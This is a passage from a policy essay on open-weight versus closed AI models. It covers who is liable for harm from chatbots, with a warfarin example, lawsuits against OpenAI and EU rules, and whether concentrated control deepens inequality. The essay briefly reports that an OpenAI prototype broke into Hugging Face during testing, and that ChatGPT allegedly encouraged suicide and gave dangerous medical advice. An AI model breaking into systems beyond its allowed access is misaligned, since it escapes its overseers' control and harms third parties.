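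Chip controls may also encourage the open-weight releases that worry supporters of the controls. A developer short of computing power, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3, can publish the weights and let other companies serve its customers.

Besides helping defenders, a longer lead could allow a longer slowdown. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run from November to January would use up about two-thirds of a 93-day lead if rivals did not also slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make the United States comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government could always call for a larger lead before slowing down.

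### Whether withholding weights still matters

Keeping a closed model's weights secret may still be useful even if open-weight developers soon match it on some tasks. Uren's June article in Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in late January, only a month or two after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The evaluators found it competitive with both on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws, the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

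Publishing a leading model's weights would eliminate the lag between it and the best open model. It would also give every other developer a better model to build on, so the next open model would probably arrive sooner. The lag of four to seven months in hacking exists partly because the leading closed developers have kept their weights private.

Very few developers can build an open-weight model close to the frontier, and in October only GLM-5.3 had reached its level on Epoch AI's hacking index. While so few companies can close the gap, each one's decision to publish or withhold weights affects how long the lag lasts. Z.ai, for example, is still withholding the weights of GLM-5.4.

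The safety case for keeping a model's weights closed weakens once an equally capable model is public. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, and GLM-5.3 has since surpassed both. Publishing the weights of Opus 4.6 now would probably add little hacking risk, though Anthropic would first have to check for other dangers, such as in biology, where nobody has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. If those checks found no serious danger, the remaining reasons to keep the model closed would be mainly commercial.

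## Who is liable when a model causes harm

The claim that closed models make it clear who is responsible for harm does not depend on how far ahead of open models they are. But an injured person who can name the company must also show that it owed them a duty of care or sold them a defective product, and that the model's output caused the injury. Even then, they can collect damages only if the company is able to pay. In December 2026, American courts were still deciding what chatbot developers owe to the people their products affect.

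### Negligence and product liability

Most American suits over harm from AI combine two kinds of claim. One is negligence, in which the injured person argues that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it and so caused the harm. They have to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the two are linked closely enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible, which lawyers call proximate cause. A criminal's decision to misuse a tool can break that link, unless the toolmaker should have foreseen the misuse.

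Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The defect may be a manufacturing fault, a bad design or a missing warning. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, one family suing OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they still have to prove causation and persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product.

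Some losses fall outside both kinds of claim. Nobel and colleagues note that American tort law generally does not compensate purely financial harm. A company that lost money to an AI-assisted fraud might therefore have no claim even against a careless developer.

### One wrong answer, two routes

Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a health chatbot whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot tells her she can. The two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

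In one version, she asked a closed developer's own app. The developer trained the model, ran it and sold her the subscription, so there is one obvious company to sue, and its records may show what the model told her. She could argue that the developer was negligent because it never tested the model on common drug interactions, or that the app was defective because it did not check for them. The company could reply that the answer was information and not a product, that it had told her in its terms not to rely on the chatbot for medical decisions, and that the leaflet in the warfarin box warned against ibuprofen. If she had read the leaflet and taken ibuprofen anyway, she might lose on causation. If she won, the company could easily pay the damages.

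In the other version, a developer publishes the weights of a model that tells people on warfarin to ask a pharmacist. A stranger fine-tunes the model to give short, confident answers and posts the altered weights under a username. A small company downloads them and runs them in its health app. The woman gets the same answer and suffers the same injury.

The app company is as easy to find as the closed developer, and her negligence claim against it might even be stronger, because it took a model that an unknown person had altered and offered it for medical questions. But a small company may have little money and no insurance.

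The person harmed may never learn who made the harmful change to the model. The original developer may be rich, but Nobel and colleagues explain why it would be hard to hold responsible. Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability. The developer gave up control over what others did with the weights, so it can deny being the proximate cause. It can also argue that nobody can put permanent safeguards into a model that anyone may modify. Nobel and colleagues conclude that releasing the components of a dangerous system, the form of openness that is hardest to reverse, may carry the least legal risk.

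The woman could answer that developers know people remove the caution from published models. That argument would be stronger against a developer whose original model had given the same bad advice. Nobel and colleagues also suggest that courts could hold a site liable for hosting a model whose misuse the site could have foreseen and prevented, though they warn that this might discourage companies from providing an essential service.

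| Whom she could sue | Can she identify them? | Did they owe her a duty? | Can she prove causation? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | Yes | Probably | Disputed, because of the leaflet | Yes |
| App company | Yes | Probably | Disputed, because of the leaflet | Perhaps not |
| Stranger who altered the weights | Perhaps never | Doubtful | Easier, if the change removed the warning | Probably not |
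| Original open-weight developer | Yes | Doubtful | Hard, because the original model gave the right advice | Often, if a court can reach it |
| Download site | Yes | Doubtful | Hard | Depends on the site |

With an open-weight model, she still has someone to sue. If a large hospital group had run the altered model, she would be in nearly the same position as the closed developer's customer. She is worse off if the app company cannot pay damages. If a fraudster runs the weights at home, the victim may have nobody to sue.

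A closed model can also reach her through another firm's app. The app company and the developer could then blame each other, much as they could with an open-weight model.

Open weights can make causation easier to prove. A plaintiff's expert could put the same question to the original and altered models hundreds of times and compare the answers. The developer of a closed model might have changed or retired it before the trial, and the plaintiff would then depend on whatever the company had kept.

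A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

### Losses larger than the company

The threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make companies careful, but it works badly when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If a company with $100 million in assets has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected loss is $10 million. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million.

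Suppose extra testing would cost $2 million and halve the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the company can pay only a tenth of the loss, so testing would reduce its own expected payment by only $500,000, and it would save money by skipping the tests. A company with over $1 billion in assets would have good reason to pay for them.

The same problem applies to rich companies if the harm is large enough. A company as rich as Anthropic could pay for a $1 billion loss, but no AI company could pay for a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, so the threat of lawsuits gives even the richest developer too little reason to guard against one. The liability argument is therefore weakest for biological disasters, which are among the main reasons people give for keeping weights secret.

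Many smaller claims can also add up. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in October, plus 29 over copyright. It argued that any lawyer seeing those numbers would consider how an OpenAI bankruptcy might play out. A Johnson & Johnson spin-off filed for bankruptcy over baby powder claims, and Meta's settlement with states over social media addiction came to $16.7 billion. Bankruptcy is speculative for OpenAI, since it depends on the company losing at least one very large case.

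A company can also be judgment-proof because a court cannot reach it. Investors value Z.ai highly, but an American who won a lawsuit against it might have to collect the damages in China.

Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, because the insurer would pay victims and could charge careless companies more. Italy has taken a step in this direction. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system can sue the responsible party's liability insurer directly. This helps victims only if the responsible party is insured.

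### Whether a chatbot is a product

Much of the American litigation depends on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that products fall under a well-developed and sometimes punitive body of law. If the chatbot is a service, however, the injured person usually has to prove negligence.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her teenage son's suicide. The federal judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks. The judge also accepted that the company owed users a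 duty, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk the company could control. The ruling let the suit go ahead but did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

If the woman on warfarin claims that the chatbot told her something false, her claim might fail because it is a complaint about ideas, but a claim that the app had no check for dangerous drug combinations might survive. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, rejects this distinction, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Goldman, a law professor, thinks intangible things should never count as products. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* argues instead that the ruling shows existing law is flexible enough to deal with AI.

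The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had built the underlying model, helped integrate it into the app and supplied cloud computing. Goldman feared that any company that let others build on its model could become strictly liable for their products. The ruling gives plaintiffs limited help against an open-weight developer that publishes a model and has no further contact with its users, because that developer has done less than Google allegedly did.

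Lawyers wrote in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* in early 2026 that courts had adopted no general theory of duty or defect for AI. According to Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, courts are extending to chatbots a design-focused approach they developed for social media.

That approach has already led a California jury to find Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and award millions of dollars. On 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict because there was evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the child regardless of the content on it. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that people suing AI companies will copy this strategy, but that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule. Meta has said it expects to win on appeal.

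OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product. It made that argument in October when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November, it asked the court on the same broad grounds to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

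### How OpenAI contests the private suits

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025. The defendants in their *First Amended Complaint* are three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. The parents had to work out which legal entities and people to hold responsible, even though ChatGPT's maker is well known.

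OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI's main evidence that something else caused his death is therefore the same chat history that helps his parents show what ChatGPT told him.

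OpenAI also relies on its contract with users. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reports that the company attributed the harm to Raine's misuse and pointed to terms that bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used the chatbot in the very way OpenAI programmed it to act, according to ThePrint. Closed developers' terms and open-source licences serve a similar purpose in court.

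Terms of use protect a company less against claims by people who never accepted them. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The mother was not the user. In such cases the company can instead deny that it owed the victim any duty. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

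Claiming ignorance as a defence becomes harder as a developer monitors more. A company that scans conversations for threats may have trouble claiming it didn't know about one, while an open-weight developer doesn't see the conversations at all. Court rulings that punish developers for what they noticed could give them a reason to monitor less closely.

Secrecy can also help closed developers avoid liability. Nobel and colleagues point out that injured people can use published system prompts, logs and safety tests to build a negligence case. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish less, which makes its failures harder to trace. Courts can still force some disclosure. In April a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and give his chat logs to the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged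 Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If he had run a model on his own computer, its developer would have had no account to lock and no logs to hand over.

California has grouped many of the private cases so that one court can manage them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the first twelve, five of which involve deaths. In four of them, the lawyers argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a criminal law against encouraging suicide. If the court accepts that argument, the families will not have to establish separately what reasonable care requires of a chatbot developer.

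### The state suits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without foundation that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as evidence that it only appeared to care about safety.

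*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) stresses that the suits use consumer-protection law. This avoids some of the difficulties families face, because a state that accuses a company of misleading the public can focus on what the company said and knew, and does not necessarily have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The approach works well against a company that advertises a finished product to millions of people, but it would be harder to use against a developer that posted weights with a warning about their limits.

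Several states also want courts to change how OpenAI works. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* says Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced testing until OpenAI adds safeguards. Iowa has brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face. A court order could correct ChatGPT for all its users, but it could not correct copies of an open-weight model that have already been published.

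The suits support part of the case for closed models, because nine states had a company to sue, with assets and a service that a judge can regulate. But West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities, and nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel and may disagree.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled by legislation whether software is a product, which American courts are still arguing about. Its revised Product Liability Directive (text reproduced by Lexaris) counts software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Injured people do not have to prove fault. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that they must prove a defect, damage and a link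 between the two, and that the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm.

The directive also makes secrecy less useful to companies. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it doesn't. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

Developers that keep control of their software take on more responsibility. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A closed developer that runs its own model can correct it at any time, so it will rarely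 avoid liability on the ground that the defect arose later. Courts will have to decide how much control an open-weight developer keeps if it can publish a corrected version but not install it.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. So can anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market. If the woman on warfarin lived in Europe, she could therefore sue the app company without proving that it was careless, even though a stranger had altered the model. The stranger might be exempt if they posted the weights as a hobby.

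The exemption may not protect companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. They give away weights but sell access to the same models, so a court could treat the free release as part of their business. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires very large operators to sign a separate agreement, so the model might not qualify as free and open-source software in any case.

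If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can be liable in its place. That works well for a product like a phone charger, but a model that people download from a foreign website may have no importer or authorised representative.

The directive leaves other gaps. Only individuals can claim under it, so a bank or hospital that lost money in an AI-assisted attack could not. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, and the two sets of rules will both apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the older rules probably apply to that release, though a health app that launched with the same weights in 2027 would be a new product. Countries also have to write the directive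 into national law. Germany is well advanced and Spain is at an early stage, while Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers the Italian MEP Brando Benifei's views on the gaps this left and his case for new European rules. One issue is who is liable for harm that a model causes during testing, before anyone sells it. OpenAI's prototype was still being tested when it broke into Hugging Face, so a law about products on the market might not cover it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring liability rules back. A Green MEP who wanted them drew a comparison with a phone charger that explodes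 in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative.

Britain is considering similar rules. Its Law Commission opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI as products, and expects to report in late 2027.

### State laws and the Senate draft

American states have mostly regulated how frontier developers manage risk, without making it easier to sue them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, but the law gives people injured by a model no new right to damages. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the clause on deaths and damage in Anthropic's draft bill resembles one in SB 53. The disasters described in these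 clauses are far larger than the injuries in most of the suits against OpenAI.

These laws could still help injured people indirectly. A family could compare what a company promised in its published framework with what it did, much as the states now cite OpenAI's broken pledge.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a version in which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test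 its products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether injured people could rely on the duty in court. A duty that only the commerce secretary could enforce would not help the woman on warfarin. The negotiators also wanted to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, which could, depending on the wording, weaken suits that rely on those laws.

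Reuters considered the bill unlikely to become law, partly because President Trump had said that existing powers were enough. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses in the November midterms and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. In October, another House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Trump could still veto either bill.

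### Whether vague duties deter open developers

Supporters of open models object that uncertain liability puts these models at a disadvantage. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont as states that have tried to codify or expand developers' liability for third parties' use of their models. Lawmakers and courts have interpreted reasonable care in very different ways, and what guidance exists comes mostly from the practices of closed developers. If reasonable care means monitoring users and banning abusers, an open-weight developer can never show it. Some bills exempt models below a cost threshold, but an open developer whose model crossed it would suddenly face unpredictable liability, with no clear way to comply.

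Nobel and colleagues warn that individuals and small teams cannot afford litigation, so a blunt liability rule could drive them out and strengthen the incumbents. The legal fees from one modest claim, even a weak one, can ruin such developers. Yet they have too little reason to worry about causing a billion-dollar disaster, because they could not pay the damages anyway (the judgment-proof problem). Raising liability across the board would increase the burden of small claims and do little to prevent disasters.

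Negligence law requires doctors, builders and drivers to take reasonable care without listing every precaution, so vagueness alone is a weak objection to a reasonable-care standard. However, open-weight developers have few of the long-established customs that those groups can rely on. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November could become a starting point. Courts could use it to judge an open-weight developer by the precautions it took before releasing a model's weights, instead of by monitoring that it cannot carry out afterwards.

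Part of open-weight developers' disadvantage also reflects a real difference in risk, because they have less power to stop misuse. Exempting them from all duty for that reason would reward developers for giving up control. But where a model is harmless, or adds nothing to what people can already download, the same duty would impose legal costs with little benefit to the public.

Lawmakers can direct liability at the people best placed to prevent a given harm. Nobel and colleagues suggest penalising the reckless release of dangerous components while protecting developers who share the information that auditors need. They also suggest a "duty to inquire" for organisations that use open models. These organisations would have to read the documentation and known warnings as thoroughly as the risk warrants, so a hospital would have to do more than someone building a game. The app company in the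 drug example would probably have failed such a duty, and the volunteer who wrote the original model's documentation would not have had to defend a lawsuit. The EU's exemption for non-commercial software follows a similar logic.

The First Amendment may also limit American lawmakers, because courts might treat published code or weights as protected speech. Legal scholars disagree about whether weights qualify.

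Stricter American rules would also burden Amazon, Nvidia and Meta more than the Chinese developers that lead in open weights. Injured people would often do better to sue the American companies that run Chinese models. Those companies could respond by demanding better test results from the developers, or by buying a closed model from a supplier that agrees to cover their losses.

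## Whether concentration deepens existing inequalities

Chatham House claims that concentrated control reproduces existing inequalities. For that to be true, a few firms must own the best models and their control must make things worse for people who were already at a disadvantage. These people may live in a poor country, speak a language with few speakers, work for a small company, do research at a public university or have to use a model under rules that someone else wrote. A closed developer could widen these gaps by charging high prices, blocking regions, favoring its best customers or denying researchers access.

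### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The figures below come from two news summaries of Microsoft's work, IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

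| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points keeps growing, but the ratio has hardly changed. In the second quarter, use grew by about 5 percent in both groups, but the South started from a lower level, so at these rates the gap in points will keep widening for some time.

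Microsoft's estimates of AI use are rough. They rest mainly on data from computers running Windows and from Microsoft products such as Bing, according to the Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. They only partly cover Apple devices, and Microsoft lacked consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China. Many people in poorer countries go online only by phone, so the estimates may miss some of their AI use.

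Microsoft attributes the gap mostly to differences in internet access, basic digital skills and electricity. The country rankings also suggest that owning the leading models has little effect on how much a country uses them. The United States, where the main closed developers are based, ranked 21st in the second quarter at 33 percent, while the United Arab Emirates reached 70.1 percent and Singapore 64.3 percent. Both of those countries are rich, which fits Microsoft's explanation.

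Price could still add to the gap, because a subscription that costs $20 a month everywhere is a minor expense for a programmer in California but a large part of a typical worker's income in Malawi. Regional blocking depends more on politics than on poverty. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some places, and the June 2026 directive applied to every foreign national, regardless of income.

With open weights, users don't need a subscription and can't be blocked by the developer, but someone still has to run the model. Mozilla compared the best models for different kinds of hardware on Artificial Analysis' index. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that the open-weight model Kimi K3 was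 only three points behind the best closed model in July. A university with one graphics processor therefore loses far more from its lack of hardware than from having to use open weights. It could rent a bigger machine, but it would then have to pay a hosting company.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises developing countries to adapt cheap "small AI", built for particular tasks, to local needs instead of building frontier models, as with the cassava app in East Africa. Adapting such models requires openly available weights or a willing developer, but not the weights of Claude Fable.

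Concentration has a clearer effect on who earns money from AI than on who uses it, because closed models account for nearly all the revenue. As people in poorer countries use closed models more, they will send more money to a few American companies. Open models would cost them less, though much of what they paid would go to foreign cloud companies.

### Widely and rarely spoken languages

A developer that depends on sales has much more reason to improve its models in Japanese, which many paying customers speak, than in te reo Māori. The Straits Times reports that models work better in English, which slows their spread in countries that use other languages, but that improvements in non-European languages are helping some of these countries catch up, particularly in Asia. In the second quarter of 2026, use rose from 22.5 to 24.7 percent in Japan and from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in South Korea.

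Those are large, wealthy markets, so the gains fit the idea that developers focus on the markets where they can earn the most. However, adoption measures language quality only indirectly, and other things may have changed in both countries. IT-Online reports that many African languages remain under-represented in the data and the models.

Publishing a model's weights helps a language community because its members can train the model further instead of starting from nothing. They don't have to persuade a company that their language is worth the expense. In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argued for open models partly because such models could reduce cultural bias.

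A model trained on very little of a language needs more text and recordings in that language, which published weights don't supply. Microsoft and the Masakhane African Languages Hub are trying to fill this gap with LINGUA Africa, a project that supports datasets, models and tools. Proprietary developers could use such datasets too, so collecting the data may help speakers whether they use open or proprietary models.

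Communities sometimes prefer less openness. The New Zealand broadcaster that is building Māori speech models left control of its recordings with the people who gave them. If it had put the recordings online for any use, a foreign company could have built a product from them and sold it back to Māori speakers. The community protects its interests by keeping control of the data, much as a closed developer does with model weights.

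### Small firms and public researchers

Large companies can negotiate prices, and some of them, such as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, get models that others can't.

Open-weight models are much cheaper. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* quotes an OpenRouter employee who puts Chinese open models at 60 to 90 percent below American prices. The American models would then cost 2.5 to 10 times as much. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a congressional report from November that gives a figure of up to 30 times per token. That is the extreme case, and it covers only models that companies reach through an API. The report does not include the cost to a company of running an open model on its own machines.

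Some companies have saved a lot by switching to open-weight models. Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that the switch saves millions.

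Revolut and SAP are large firms, and the savings alone do not show that small firms are catching up. In a Capgemini survey that Cybernews cites, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year. If large and small firms both cut their costs by 90 percent, small firms can afford tools they had to do without, but their large competitors get cheaper tools too.

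Mozilla's developer survey gives some evidence on who can use open models successfully. Of the developers surveyed, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones and half used both. Larger companies did no better at getting open models into production, which is mildly encouraging for small firms. Mozilla attributes the difficulty more to poor tools than to small budgets. Location made more difference. In South Asia, 31 percent of developers complained of a lack of specialised support, compared with 16 percent in North America. Mozilla's regional breakdown has no entry for Africa.

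Computing power is the main barrier for public researchers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article written when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, notes that Nvidia's H100 chip cost $40,000 and that Google had built a supercomputer with 26,000 of them. At that price, the chips alone would have cost about $1 billion. Few universities could spend that much on a single machine, and companies have since built larger ones.

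Public researchers can still lead in a narrower field. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boltz-1, a biology model from an MIT clinic that was released with its training data and matched the best results in its field. The paper adds that academic and non-profit projects usually get less attention and use than large corporate models.

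Open weights let these researchers study a strong model, but they still cannot repeat the training run that produced it or test how different training would have changed it, because only those with enough chips can run such experiments.

### Those who set the rules

A closed developer decides what its model will refuse, whose accounts it will close and how the model answers political questions. Smith and colleagues call the last of these a kind of "value-encoding" power, the power to build one's values into a system that others use. They also describe the power to decide what counts as "open" and the power that comes from controlling infrastructure. Their paper reports on a workshop where participants from several sectors tried to agree on what responsible openness would involve.

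Nobody has a good measure of this inequality, but the share of business that a few developers handle gives some idea of its size. If Kostanyan is right that three providers handle most of American companies' AI use through APIs, then three sets of rules govern most of that use. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that the real question is who writes the rules, and how they affect smaller companies and the countries "trying to build without permission".

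A skilled user can change the rules in an open-weight model, but most users never will. A firm in Brazil that adapts Alibaba's Qwen to read contracts has no commercial reason to retrain the model's answers about Chinese history, so it will probably leave them unchanged. Smith and colleagues cite users who found that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. Such inherited choices can spread widely. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Stanford researchers found that 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models.

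Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that people who want to "democratise" AI may want more people to use it, more people to build it, its profits to be shared more widely, or the public to have a say in how it develops. Publishing a model's weights mainly helps more people use and build AI. It does little to share the profits, except through lower prices, and the developer still decides what to train and when to publish. A farmer whose bank uses an open model to judge loan applications has no more say in the decision than if the model were closed.

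### Computing, data and distribution

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known version of this objection in their 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accepted that open models can be more transparent and that others can reuse and extend them. But besides a model, an AI company needs data, people to prepare it, software for building models, a great deal of computing power and a way to reach customers. A few large companies control most of these, and they keep that control when someone publishes weights. Widder and colleagues therefore argued that openness alone would not break up the concentration of power, and that large companies could use talk of openness to fend off regulation.

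A company can give away software for building AI models and gain influence over everyone who uses it. Smith, Widder and colleagues point to PyTorch, a free toolkit that came from Meta. Whoever directs the development of such a toolkit influences which methods are easy for researchers to try.

The figures on hardware support Widder and colleagues. *An Antimonopoly Approach* puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95 percent. Nvidia depends on Taiwan's TSMC to make the chips, and the most advanced chip factories depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. A hospital that moves from Claude to Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server may well still pay the same cloud company, which will have bought its chips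 from Nvidia.

Distribution has become more concentrated since 2024. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, and the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, as Mozilla notes. Each deal gives a large company influence over how people find and pay for open models, though anyone who already has the weights keeps them.

The argument has held up less well for the models themselves. Moonshot and Z.ai have published models close to the frontier despite restrictions on which chips they can buy. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone without the biggest companies' computing power could do this. According to the congressional report that Uren discusses, 60 percent of the tokens that American customers requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models. That share is higher than in the market as a whole because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around,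 but it also excludes companies' private use of open models.

Open weights have weakened the closed developers' control over models but have had little effect on the companies that supply chips and servers. A small firm may care most about having a cheaper model. A government that wants control of its own AI would also have to deal with those suppliers.

### Free services and the costs of misuse

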